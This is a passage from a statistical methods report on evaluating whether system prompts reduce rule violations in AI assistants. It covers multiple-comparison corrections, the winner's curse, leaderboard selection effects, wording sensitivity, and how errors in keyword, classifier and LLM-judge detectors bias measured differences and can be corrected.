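Testing several candidates also produces more false alarms. If the developer runs independent tests of eight useless system prompts against the plain model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so each of the eight p-values has to be below 0.05/8 = 0.00625 to count as significant. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is less strict. The developer sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7 and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. If the two smallest are 0.004 and 0.007, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, but both are significant under Holm, because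 0.007 is below 0.05/7, which is about 0.0071.

On a small test, a system prompt has almost no chance of meeting the Bonferroni threshold. The plain model violated the rule on 8 of the pharmacy's 20 test prompts. Even a system prompt that fixed all eight and added no violations would miss the threshold, with an exact p-value of 0.0078. Under the earlier sample-size formula, eight comparisons need about 1.6 times as many test prompts as one comparison to keep 80% power, and 28 need twice as many.

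The correction can change conclusions on large tests too. Chandrahas found three MMLU gaps not significant with Holm's method, but without the correction their p-values would be between about 0.02 and 0.03. Chandrahas stresses that the correction must count every comparison the researcher made, even those left out of the published table, but a developer who tuned a system prompt by hand can't supply that number.

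A winner that passes the Bonferroni test still has an inflated score, because the test corrects only the p-value. The stricter threshold makes the exaggeration worse, since only larger observed differences can pass it. Widened intervals like Arawjo's allow for selection, but they are centred on the inflated estimate. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers an interval designed for the winner, which adapts to how much bias the selection has introduced. This interval is useful when new data are impossible to get. If the developer can collect a fresh test set, a single comparison on it needs no correction.

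A strict significance test is also a poor rule for deciding which edits to keep during development. When Hu and Tang accepted a rewrite only if it passed McNemar's test, their models missed most of the available improvement on one task. It makes more sense to use a looser rule during development and save the strict test for the final claim.

### Publishing the best of several private versions

Companies can do the same with whole models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer, and the votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies were testing many unreleased models there and publishing only the result they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

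To show that this could raise a score without improving a model, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models ranked between them.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argued that any company could test private versions under a policy published in March 2024, and that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. In its own simulation, picking the best of 50 identical versions after 3,000 votes added only about 11 points, an advantage that fades as new votes arrive.

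LMArena is right that a 17-point gap between identical copies is unremarkable. The reported margins of error are about 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10 if they are 95% margins. But a company that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from this noise. With a standard error of 10 points, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above its true score. This is compatible with LMArena's figure of 11 because the error shrinks as votes accumulate.

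Singh and colleagues' simulation is weak evidence for the size of the effect. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical rebuttal, adds that the simulation mixes real differences between versions with random error. Finding a truly better version is a legitimate use of a benchmark, so only the gain from random error counts as bias.

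LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than 10 versions of a model in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release. Fresh votes are the right remedy, but they remove all of the excess in the score only if they replace the earlier votes. If 3,000 earlier votes still count, adding 2,000 new ones removes only about two fifths of the excess. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, would go further and have the site publish every result permanently, which would also let readers count the versions tested.

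### Different wordings of the same instruction

The pharmacy's result applies to one particular text. A developer who claims that telling the assistant not to state doses reduces violations is claiming this for any reasonable wording of that instruction, and the tested wording may have been unusually good or bad.

Sclar and colleagues studied the effects of paraphrasing and formatting prompts in 2023, and a large study by Mizrahi and colleagues in 2024 found significant differences in accuracy between versions of the same instruction. More recent work suggests that scoring methods caused much of the variation. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 versions of the instructions on six benchmarks. On one set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under a rigid scoring method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When an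 LLM judge decided whether each answer was correct, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

Stable averages can hide changes on individual questions. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers given under all 12 versions to 50 questions from each benchmark. On 27% of the questions, at least one version changed whether the answer was correct. On the hardest benchmark, the share was 48%. These changes largely cancel out over hundreds of questions but may not over 20 test prompts.

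Wording still strongly affects some current models' outputs on open-ended tasks. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how novel a model's outputs are, gave Mistral Large 4 an average score of 5.16 with the original instructions and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five paraphrases. Mistral Large 4 was the most sensitive model tested, and each average came from only 10 outputs, so the winner's curse probably explains part of the difference between its scores. None of these studies counted rule violations, so they are only indirect evidence about safety instructions.

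Developers can't avoid the problem by learning which wordings work best. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 sets of instructions for LLM judges on six features, such as whether the text assigns the judge a role. None of the features consistently made different models agree more. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes earlier work in which even strong models did much worse with their least favourable wording, and that wording was often impossible to predict.

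A claim about an instruction's content therefore needs a sample of wordings as well as a sample of test prompts. If the effect varies between wordings with a standard deviation *τ*, and the developer tests *J* of them on the same *n* test prompts, the standard error of the average effect is roughly

√(*τ*²/*J* + σ²/*n*)

where σ²/*n* is the squared standard error from the test prompts. Suppose *τ* is 8 points and 300 test prompts give a standard error of 3.1 points. With one wording, the total is 8.6 points, and no number of extra test prompts can bring it below 8. With eight wordings, it falls to about 4.2.

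The developer should write the wordings before seeing any results, ideally with help from people who haven't read the original, and report the average and range across all eight. Reporting only the best one would bring back the winner's curse. To compare two instructions, such as one that bans stating doses and one that refers customers to a pharmacist, the developer needs several wordings of each, because otherwise one lucky phrase could decide the result. If the pharmacy only wants to know whether its own final text works, it can test that text alone and limit the claim to it.

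## Errors in automatic violation detectors

Every calculation so far assumes that the labels are correct, but a pharmacist who read the same 40 outputs might not agree with the detector's counts of 8 and 3 violations. Some labelling errors only make a real improvement look smaller, but others make an improvement appear where there is none.

### How the three kinds of detector work

A keyword rule flags any output that contains a listed word or pattern. The pharmacy's developer might flag every answer with a number followed by "mg". The rule is quick to run and easy to inspect, and it always gives the same label to the same text, but it ignores meaning. It would flag "We stock ibuprofen in 200 mg tablets", which recommends no dose, and miss the dosing advice in "Take two now and one more at bedtime".

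Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, describe a keyword score that can rank a refusal as more harmful than a harmful answer. The score adds ten points for each listed word an output contains, up to 100. It also counts listed words inside longer words, so "harm" matches "harmless". In one of their examples, a polite refusal containing the words "address", "harmful" and "illegal" gets 30 points. A dangerous answer that contains none of the listed words gets 0.

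A trained classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to score text, often between 0 and 1. The developer flags outputs above some threshold, and lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more harmless outputs. Classifiers usually handle rewording better than keyword rules, but they are less reliable on text unlike their training examples. They also reflect the original labellers' definition of a violation, so a classifier trained on toxic comments is unlikely to flag a friendly answer that recommends too much ibuprofen.

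An LLM judge receives instructions, the output and usually the test prompt, and writes a verdict. It needs no training examples and can apply a rule as soon as the developer writes it. Its verdicts depend on the underlying model and the wording of its instructions, and they may reflect an output's tone or topic more than its content.

Detectors can disagree completely about the same text. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models what should be done in situations such as housing assistance and caregiving, each involving an American or North Korean person with a mental health condition. One model, Llama 3.1, refused 91 times, and the researchers ran seven detectors of biased language on those refusals.

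| Detector | Kind | Refusals flagged as biased |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon | Keyword rule | 3.3% |
| HurtLex | Keyword rule | 100% |
| toxic-bert | Trained classifier | 0% |
| Gemma 3 (4.3B) | LLM judge | 69.2% |
| Gemma 3 (1B) | LLM judge | 98.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | LLM judge | 8.8% |
| Mistral (7.2B) | LLM judge | 0% |

HurtLex, a dictionary of offensive words, flagged every refusal because the software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is in the dictionary. Without that entry, it flagged 25% of refusals. A system prompt that made refusals more common would greatly increase the violations counted by HurtLex but not those counted by toxic-bert. The two Gemma judges flagged most outputs of any kind.

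### Sensitivity, specificity and percent agreement

Two numbers describe a detector's errors. Suppose the pharmacist labels 1,000 of the assistant's outputs and finds 100 violations, and the developer compares these labels with the detector's.

| | Detector flags | Detector does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Compliant output | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

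Sensitivity is the share of true violations that the detector flags, here 90/100 = 0.9. Specificity is the share of compliant outputs that it leaves unflagged, here 810/900 = 0.9. The 10 unflagged violations are misses, and the 90 flagged compliant outputs are false alarms. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, here 0.8. It is 1 for a perfect detector, 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to violations, and negative for one that flags compliant outputs at a higher rate than violations, as the keyword score would in Akram and colleagues' example.

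Many papers report only percent agreement, the share of outputs on which the detector and people give the same label. For the pharmacy's detector, this is (90 + 810)/1,000 = 90%. A detector that never flags anything would also reach 90%, because 900 of the outputs are compliant. The table shows how the pharmacy's detector performs at other violation rates, with its sensitivity and specificity still at 0.9. Cohen's kappa is agreement rescaled so that 0 is the level expected by chance. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are true violations.

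| True violation rate | Agreement | Agreement if nothing is ever flagged | Cohen's kappa | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 0.80 | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 0.59 | 50% |
| 2% | 90% | 98% | 0.24 | 16% |

When violations are rare enough, a detector that never flags anything has higher agreement than a useful one, but its kappa is always 0. However, kappa also falls as violations become rarer, even if the detector hasn't changed. A kappa or precision from one test therefore doesn't carry over to another with a different violation rate.

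Percent agreement also doesn't show the direction of the errors. Mu and colleagues' LLM judge agreed with their own labels on 94% of 134 outputs, which leaves about eight disagreements. The judge made the systems look better than they were if all eight were missed violations, and worse if all eight were false alarms.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared how well a keyword rule and WildGuard, a trained classifier, detect refusals. The researchers collected outputs for the 450 prompts in XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound similar, such as a question about how to "annihilate" bed bugs. Three of the researchers labelled every output. The keyword rule matched their labels on 90.0% of outputs and WildGuard on 96.3%.

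Those percentages cover only the 401 outputs that the researchers all labelled the same way. On all 450, WildGuard agreed with the majority label 89.5% of the time. By subtraction, it matched the majority on only about 17 of the 49 disputed outputs, which is worse than guessing. In the examples that Joad and colleagues give, WildGuard labelled the output a refusal each time, including one that asked for more details before recommending a restaurant. WildGuard seems to count hesitant or partial answers as refusals more often than people do, although Joad and colleagues describe these as ambiguous cases of partial help rather than systematic errors.

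Disputed outputs matter a great deal in a test of a system prompt, because a rule against stating doses will probably produce more half-answers, such as a refusal followed by general advice. Leaving them out means testing the detector only on the easy cases. The results also can't show how well either detector finds violations, because an output can contain both a refusal and a violation, as when an assistant says "I can't give medical advice" and then states a dose.

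### How errors change the measured difference

Flags come from two sources, violations that the detector catches and compliant outputs that it flags by mistake. If *p* is the true violation rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, the flagged rate is

*F* = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*)

Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives

*F* = (1 − *Sp*) + *p* × *J*

If the detector has the same sensitivity and specificity on both systems, the term 1 − *Sp* is the same for both and disappears when one flagged rate is subtracted from the other:

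*F*₀ − *F*₁ = *J* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁)

The measured difference in violation rates is the true difference multiplied by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Suppose the pharmacy's true violation rates are 40% for the plain model and 15% for the prompted system. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.9, the flagged rates are 42% and 22%, so the measured drop is 20 percentage points instead of 25. The relative reduction falls from 62.5% to 48%.

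Detector errors also make a test less powerful, because they shrink the measured difference between the systems and add disagreements unrelated to the systems' behaviour. If the errors on the two systems' outputs are independent, the earlier sample-size formula gives about 72 test prompts instead of 37. But if the error rates are equal for both systems, a useless system prompt still has an expected difference of zero.

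Detector errors that differ between the prompted system and the baseline are much more dangerous. In this example, the system prompt doesn't change the violation rate, but the detector is less sensitive and more specific on the prompted system's outputs.

| | Baseline | Prompted system |
|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Specificity | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| Violations caught (share of all outputs) | 18% | 12% |
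| False alarms (share of all outputs) | 8% | 2.4% |
| Flagged rate | 26% | 14.4% |

The developer would announce that the system prompt had cut violations by 45%. If the two systems' flags are independent, this difference has an 80% chance of being significant in a test with about 185 prompts, and a higher chance in a larger test.

When the true rates are equal, the false difference is

*p* × (*Se*₀ − *Se*₁) + (1 − *p*) × (*Sp*₁ − *Sp*₀)

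In the example, this is 6 points from the lower sensitivity plus 5.6 points from the higher specificity. When violations are rarer, almost all of it comes from the difference in specificity, because most outputs are compliant. If the true rate were 1% in both systems, the flagged rates would be 10.8% and 3.6%. Violations would appear to have fallen by two thirds, but nearly all of the change would be in false alarms.

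Detector errors that differ between the two systems can also hide a real improvement. Suppose a system prompt cuts the violation rate from 20% to 10%, and the detector's sensitivity is 0.9 on both systems. If the detector flags some of the prompted system's refusals as violations, so that its specificity is 0.97 on the baseline but 0.85 on the prompted system, the flagged rate rises from 20.4% to 22.5%.

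### Why a system prompt makes unequal errors likely

A system prompt changes the text the detector reads. The pharmacy's plain model might answer a dose question with "400 mg every six hours", which the keyword rule catches. The prompted system is told not to state doses, so when it gives one anyway it may do so less directly, for example with "one more tablet should be fine", which the rule misses. The prompted system also mentions milligrams less often in harmless answers, which reduces false alarms. Sensitivity therefore falls and specificity rises, as in the table, and both changes favour the prompted system.

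Answer length alone can also change the flagged rate. Suppose each harmless sentence has a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm. A compliant 20-sentence answer then has an 18% chance of being flagged, compared with 5% for a five-sentence one. A system prompt that only asked for short answers would lower the flagged rate without preventing any violations.

Detectors that search for refusal phrases can also make errors. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences for models that accept spoken questions. One of them, AdaShield, is a prompt that tells the model to answer "I am sorry" if a request is unethical, illegal or dangerous. *SARSteer* counted refusals with a keyword list that includes "I am sorry" and comes from the same earlier paper as AdaShield. The detector will therefore catch any refusal that follows AdaShield's instructions, but it may miss refusals that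 other systems word differently. The list also includes "avoid" and "It's important to note", which are common in helpful answers.

A detail as small as the shape of an apostrophe can make a detector miss violations in one group of outputs and not another. When Kashif and colleagues counted Llama 3.1's refusals, their search pattern initially recognised "can't" only with a straight apostrophe. The model had used a curly one in 20 of its 58 refusals to questions about North Koreans, and in none of its 33 refusals to questions about Americans. The pattern's sensitivity was therefore 66% for North Koreans and 100% for Americans. It found 38 refusals against 33, a ratio of 1.15, when the true ratio was 1.76. This study compared nationalities, but the same gap could easily arise between a prompted system and its baseline if the system prompt contained a sample refusal with a curly apostrophe.

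Akram and colleagues' results show what can happen when a model's style changes between two measurements. They trained three versions of Llama 2 to resist harmful training data, then trained each one further on 500 harmful examples. They tested each version on ten harmful requests before and after this further training.

| Version | Refusals before | Refusals after | Keyword harm score before | Keyword harm score after |
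|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaccineBooster | 100% | 20% | 24 | 20 |
| Vaccine-Only | 100% | 30% | 26 | 26 |
| Booster-Only | 100% | 50% | 27 | 19 |

The models refused far less often after the harmful training, yet the harm score fell or stayed the same. OpenAI's moderation service, a separate detector, flagged 40% of the first version's outputs after the training. Akram and colleagues explain that refusals contain many of the words on the harm score's list, so the score drops when answers replace refusals. They therefore use the moderation score as their main measure of harmful content. The exact refusal rates are unreliable, since a second run of the first version kept 40% of its refusals instead of 20%, but the harm score fell in that run too. If a system prompt turned harmful answers into refusals, a developer using the harm score could conclude that the prompt had made the model worse.

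LLM judges also react to style. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites earlier work by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Those judges were choosing between outputs, so the figure isn't an error rate for detecting violations. But a similar bias could distort tests of system prompts, because many system prompts make models more apologetic.

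### Forty-three false alarms and three misses

Lin and colleagues used an LLM judge to count harmful answers and checked its decisions against human labels. Their defence, SARSteer, adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity to push it towards refusing. It isn't a system prompt, but the measurement problem is the same because it changes how the model writes. Annotators labelled 500 outputs from five models, with and without SARSteer, and didn't know which model or condition an output came from or what the judge had decided.

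| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 271 | 43 | 314 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 | 186 |

The detector flags 183 of 186 violations (98.4% sensitivity) and clears 271 of 314 non-violations (86.3% specificity). Agreement is 90.8%, with a kappa of 0.81. In all 43 false alarms, the model refuses clearly and then adds harmless material, such as an explanation of the danger or advice on prevention.

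Lin and colleagues conclude that the judge overestimates harm, and that SARSteer's improvement is therefore "if anything, *under-estimated*". Each flagged rate is probably too high, because at these error rates false alarms outnumber misses unless more than about 89% of outputs are harmful. But the improvement is the difference between two overestimated rates, which can be too large or too small.

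If the judge made errors at the same rate with and without SARSteer, the conclusion about the improvement would hold, and the measured drop would be about 85% of the true one. But Lin and colleagues report the 43 false alarms only as a total. Suppose half of the 314 safe outputs came from each condition, and 40 of the 43 false alarms came from models without SARSteer, perhaps because SARSteer made refusals shorter and removed the explanations that triggered false alarms. The false alarm rates would be 25% without SARSteer and 2% with it. If 20% of outputs were really harmful in both conditions, the judge would flag 40% without SARSteer and 21% with it, and the 19-point drop would be due entirely to the judge's errors.

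The opposite is also plausible, because SARSteer may turn harmful answers into the kind of refusal with an explanation that the judge flags by mistake. In that case, Lin and colleagues are right. Counting the 43 separately for each condition would show the direction of the bias.

False alarms can't fully explain SARSteer's largest effects. On Qwen2-Audio, the share of answers the judge labeled harmful fell from 51.6% to 10.8% on the paper's main set of spoken questions. Even with the uneven split above, the true drop would be about 27 points instead of 41. On Voxtral-Mini, however, the share fell only from 34% to 30%, and a gap of about 6 points between the two false alarm rates could account for the whole drop.

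The pooled error rates are uncertain too. The judge flagged 45% of the 500 labelled outputs, but on the paper's main test set it flagged an average of only about 24% for the same five models, with and without SARSteer. The labelled sample probably contains too many flagged outputs, which makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. Reweighting the sample so that 24% of outputs are flagged lowers sensitivity to about 96% and raises specificity to about 94%. This oversampling would also explain why the false alarm rate in the labelled sample is 13.7%, when the judge flagged only 10.8% of all Qwen2-Audio's outputs with SARSteer, including the harmful ones.

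### When people label only the flagged outputs

*A Coin Flip for Safety* used a more extreme sample. The researchers collected outputs from four openly released models on 100 harmful requests, and the automatic detector StrongREJECT scored each output from 0 to 1. People labelled only outputs that scored above 0.5. Of the 6,642 labels, 1,437 were "harmful" and 5,205 were "harmless".

The paper prints 78% beside the harmful count of 1,437 and 22% beside the harmless count, but 1,437 is 21.6% of the total, 6,642. The percentages appear to be swapped, rather than the counts. People rated the outputs from 1 to 5, with 3 and above counting as harmful, and the paper notes that higher ratings were less common. If each rating is rarer than the one below it, at most 60% of the outputs can be harmful, so 78% is too high. The introduction gives the total as 6,442, but the 2,370 labels from the researchers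 and 4,272 from a labelling service add up to 6,642.

StrongREJECT's precision on these outputs was therefore 21.6%, meaning nearly four out of five flags were false alarms. Its precision could be much higher on other tests, particularly where harmful outputs are more common. Precision also depends on what counts as harmful. The labellers counted partial compliance as harmful even if the information was wrong, and a narrower definition would have lowered the precision further.

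False alarms matter even more if a test generates several outputs per test prompt and counts any flag as a failure. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a system that never breaks a rule would fail 23% of test prompts with five runs each, and almost all of them with 100 runs each. A developer who uses repeated runs should average the labels for each test prompt instead of failing it for a single flag.

StrongREJECT's sensitivity can't be estimated from these labels because nobody checked the outputs it left unflagged. The researchers explain that most of those were obvious refusals and that labelling them would have used up the budget. Leaving them out makes sense for studying false alarms, but if even a small share were harmful, the detector could have missed many violations. With 100,000 unflagged outputs, for example, its sensitivity would be 93% if one in 1,000 was harmful (100 missed violations)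 and 59% if one in 100 was (1,000 missed). Telling these cases apart would require labelling a random sample of the unflagged outputs.

The coin flip in the title refers to four other detectors, which the researchers tested on a selection of 2,746 labelled outputs, half harmful and half harmless. Their average accuracy was 57% in the text and 53% in a figure caption, where guessing would give 50%. But StrongREJECT had already flagged every output in this selection, rightly or wrongly, so an exact copy of it would flag them all and score exactly 50%, however accurate it was on ordinary outputs. The result shows that the four detectors are poor at telling StrongREJECT's true alarms from its false ones, which is harder than detecting violations in general.

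It also shows that detectors tend to make the same mistakes. One of the four detectors was right on only 17% of the outputs that the other three all got wrong. If a developer checks an LLM judge's labels with a second judge, the second may therefore repeat the first one's errors instead of catching them.

The detectors' accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the outputs. On the same kind of plain request, one detector correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Some combinations of model and test had little more than 100 labelled outputs, so chance may explain part of the gap. If the gap is real, the detector would make errors at different rates in a comparison of those two models, even without a system prompt.

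## Validating a detector and correcting the comparison

To find out whether a detector treats two systems alike, the developer must compare the detector's labels with people's labels, separately for each system. The outputs that people label for this purpose are called the calibration set.

1. **Fix the detector.** The developer settles the keyword list, the classifier's threshold or the LLM judge's model and instructions before anyone labels the calibration set. If a disagreement in that set leads to an edit, the developer needs a new set.
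2. **Draw outputs at random from each system.** In a paired comparison, Arawjo recommends drawing test prompts at random and labelling both systems' outputs on each one.
3. **Blind the labellers.** They see the test prompt and the output, in shuffled order, but not which system wrote it or what the detector decided.
4. **Have two people label each output independently.** The developer measures how often they agree, and a third person, also blind, settles the disagreements.
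5. **Calculate sensitivity and specificity for each system,** with a confidence interval for each.

Blinding is rarely perfect, because a labeller may learn to recognise the prompted system's style. It still prevents the most obvious bias, judging a borderline answer leniently because it came from the system with the safety rule.

Agreement between human labelers matters because the corrections below all treat their labels as the truth. If two pharmacists can't agree on whether "one more tablet should be fine" states a dose, the developer has to clarify the rule before measuring any detector against it.

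The next table shows what the developer might find with 100 labelled outputs per system, in the earlier example where a useless system prompt seemed to cut violations by 45%. The ranges are 95% Wilson intervals.

| | Baseline | Prompted system |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Sensitivity | 90% (70% to 97%) | 60% (39% to 78%) |
| Compliant outputs left unflagged | 72 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
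| Specificity | 90% (81% to 95%) | 98% (91% to 99%) |

Even with 200 labels in total, the 30-point gap in sensitivity isn't statistically significant (p = 0.065 by Fisher's exact test, which compares two independent proportions). A developer couldn't conclude from this that the detector works equally well on both systems, because the sample is too small to rule out a difference.

### When violations are rare

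If a system breaks the rule in 5% of its outputs, a random sample of 30 contains 1.5 violations on average and has a 21% chance of containing none. If the sample contains two and the detector flags both, the exact 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 16% to 100%. Finding 30 violations would take about 600 random outputs from each system.

The developer can find more violations with the same amount of labelling by sampling flagged outputs at a higher rate than the others, then weighting the results to correct for the imbalance. Suppose one system has produced 1,000 outputs and the detector flagged 140 of them. People label a random sample of 100 flagged outputs and another of 200 from the remaining 860.

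| | Outputs | Labelled | Violations found | Each label stands for | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 100 | 32 | 1.4 outputs | 44.8 |
| Not flagged | 860 | 200 | 1 | 4.3 outputs | 4.3 |

The estimated sensitivity is 44.8/(44.8 + 4.3), or 91%. Without the weights, it would be 32/33, or 97%. Omitting the weights would lower the estimated specificity from 90% to 75%, because the labelled sample contains far too many false alarms.

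This sample contains 33 violations, compared with about 15 expected in 300 random outputs. The estimate of missed violations depends on a single violation found among the 200 labelled outputs that the detector did not flag. The exact interval for that rate extends to 2.8%, which would mean about 24 missed violations and a sensitivity of 65%. The developer therefore needs to label many unflagged outputs, even though most are compliant. If the detector gives a score, the developer can label more of the outputs just below the threshold, as long as they know each output's chance of being drawn.

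Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) take a related approach in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They label a pilot sample of about ten correct and ten incorrect outputs, then use the results to decide how many more of each to include. This produces shorter intervals for the same number of labels, but it requires choosing outputs by their true label. A developer with a collection of known violations can do that. With fresh outputs, someone has to read them first to find the violations.

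### Correcting each flagged rate

Once the developer knows a detector's error rates, they can work backwards from the flagged rate to the true one. The flagged rate, as before, is *F* = (1 − *Sp*) + *p* × *J*. Subtracting the false-alarm term and dividing by *J* gives

*p* = (*F* + *Sp* − 1) / *J*

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It works only if *J* is above zero. In the example, the detector flagged 26% of the baseline's outputs and 14.4% of the prompted system's. The corrected rates are (0.26 − 0.10)/0.80 = 20% for the baseline and (0.144 − 0.03)/0.57 = 20% for the prompted system, so the apparent improvement disappears.

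Suppose the developer had labelled only the baseline's outputs, to save money, and used the detector's error rates on those outputs to correct both systems' results. The prompted system's corrected rate would then be (0.144 − 0.10)/0.80 = 5.5%.

| | Baseline | Prompted system | Apparent drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 26% | 14.4% | 11.6 |
| Each system's own error rates | 20% | 20% | 0 |
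| The baseline's error rates for both | 20% | 5.5% | 14.5 |

Correcting both systems with the same error rates divides the measured difference by *J*. This is right if the detector's error rates are the same for both systems. If they aren't, the shared correction is worse than none because it also enlarges the false part of the difference, here from 11.6 points to 14.5. With a *J* of 0.3, a false difference would more than triple.

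The corrected rate is also less certain than the flagged rate, because the error rates are estimates. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance, which in this report's terms is

[ *F*(1 − *F*)/*n* + *p*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *p*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ ] / *J*²

where *n* is the number of outputs labelled only by the detector, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of violations and compliant outputs in the calibration set. Running the detector on more outputs reduces only the first term. A weak detector makes everything worse, because the whole expression is divided by *J*².

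Lee and colleagues tested a confidence interval based on this variance, with small adjustments for small samples. In simulations with 1,000 test outputs and 200 calibration outputs, it contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The ordinary interval around the raw judge score almost never did, except at a few accuracies where the judge's two kinds of error canceled out. The team also used real votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often each of six models beat its opponents, measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model. These intervals contained the true win rate between 95% and 99% of the time, but their average widths were 18 to 27 points, too wide to settle most comparisons between system prompts.

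A developer who has paid people to label 100 outputs could also ignore the detector and report the share of violations among those 100. Lee and colleagues worked out when the detector is worth using, assuming that it can label an unlimited number of outputs for free. When the true rate is near 50% and sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the Rogan–Gladen estimate to have lower variance than the human-labeled share. Rates further from 50% require more, and by the same formula a violation rate of 5% requires about 96%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

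### Combining human labels with detector scores

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels instead. The developer takes the violation rate among the labelled outputs and adjusts it according to what the detector finds in the rest:

estimate = human rate on labelled outputs + *λ* × (flagged rate on unlabelled outputs − flagged rate on labelled outputs)

Suppose people find violations in 24 of the prompted system's 100 labelled outputs. The detector flags 17% of those 100 and 14.4% of the other 500. The labelled sample apparently has a higher violation rate than the rest, so the estimate should come down. With *λ* = 0.62, the corrected estimate is 24 − 0.62 × (17 − 14.4), or 22.4%.

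If the labelled outputs are a random sample, the detector's bias affects both flagged rates equally and cancels out, so the developer doesn't need to estimate sensitivity or specificity. The weight *λ* controls how much the detector counts. In PPI++, a refined version of the method, the developer estimates the weight that gives the smallest variance. This weight is close to zero for a useless detector, so the result then depends almost entirely on the human labels.

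The table compares the methods for the running example, with 600 outputs from each system, of which people label 100. The calculations treat the two systems' outputs as independent.

| Method | SE, baseline (points) | SE, prompted system (points) | SE, difference (points) | Bias in the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged rates, no correction | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| Human labels only | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 0 |
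| Rogan–Gladen, own error rates | 4.5 | 5.4 | 7.0 | about 0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.4 | about 0 |

The uncorrected comparison has the smallest standard error, but its estimate is wrong. The Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise here than discarding the detector's labels, and prediction-powered inference is more precise than either.

How much the detector helps depends on *ρ*², the squared correlation between its labels and people's. Arawjo uses the formula

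effective labels = *N*ₗ / [1 − *ρ*²(1 − *N*ₗ/*N*)]

where *N*ₗ is the number of labelled outputs and *N* the total. In the example, the 100 labels are worth about 180 for the baseline and 154 for the prompted system. From simulations, Arawjo suggests aiming for a *ρ*² of at least 0.4, which makes the labels worth roughly 1.5 times their number, and dropping the judge if *ρ*² is below 0.2. In a paired comparison, the relevant correlation is between the differences that people find and the differences that the detector finds. A detector may do well on single outputs but poorly on this measure.

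The two methods also rest on different assumptions. Rogan–Gladen requires the detector's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in the calibration set and the test, but the violation rate can differ. Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled outputs to be representative, including in their violation rate. When Lee and colleagues simulated a test with 50% correct answers and calibration sets with 25% to 75%, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased. The simulation kept the judge's error rates constant, so its results don't cover cases where those rates change.

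This advantage matters to a developer who wants to reuse an old calibration set after customers' questions have changed. It matters much less in a new test of a system prompt, where the developer can label a sample of the test's own outputs. That sample is representative by design, so prediction-powered inference is usually the better choice.

With only 15 to 50 labels, though, the estimate of *λ* is noisy, and PPI++ can do worse than human labels alone. Arawjo's software pulls *λ* towards a more stable value and widens the interval to allow for the remaining uncertainty. It doesn't apply the method with fewer than 15 labels per condition, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. These minimums are meant to keep the correction stable, and the result can still be imprecise. At a violation rate of 5%, the rate estimated from 30 human labels has a standard error of 4 percentage points, nearly as large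 as the rate itself.

When a detector agrees with people on every output in a small calibration set, the software treats it as perfect, although 30 agreements out of 30 are compatible with a disagreement rate of up to about 10%. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary outputs per condition, one false alarm and one miss, and disclosing them.

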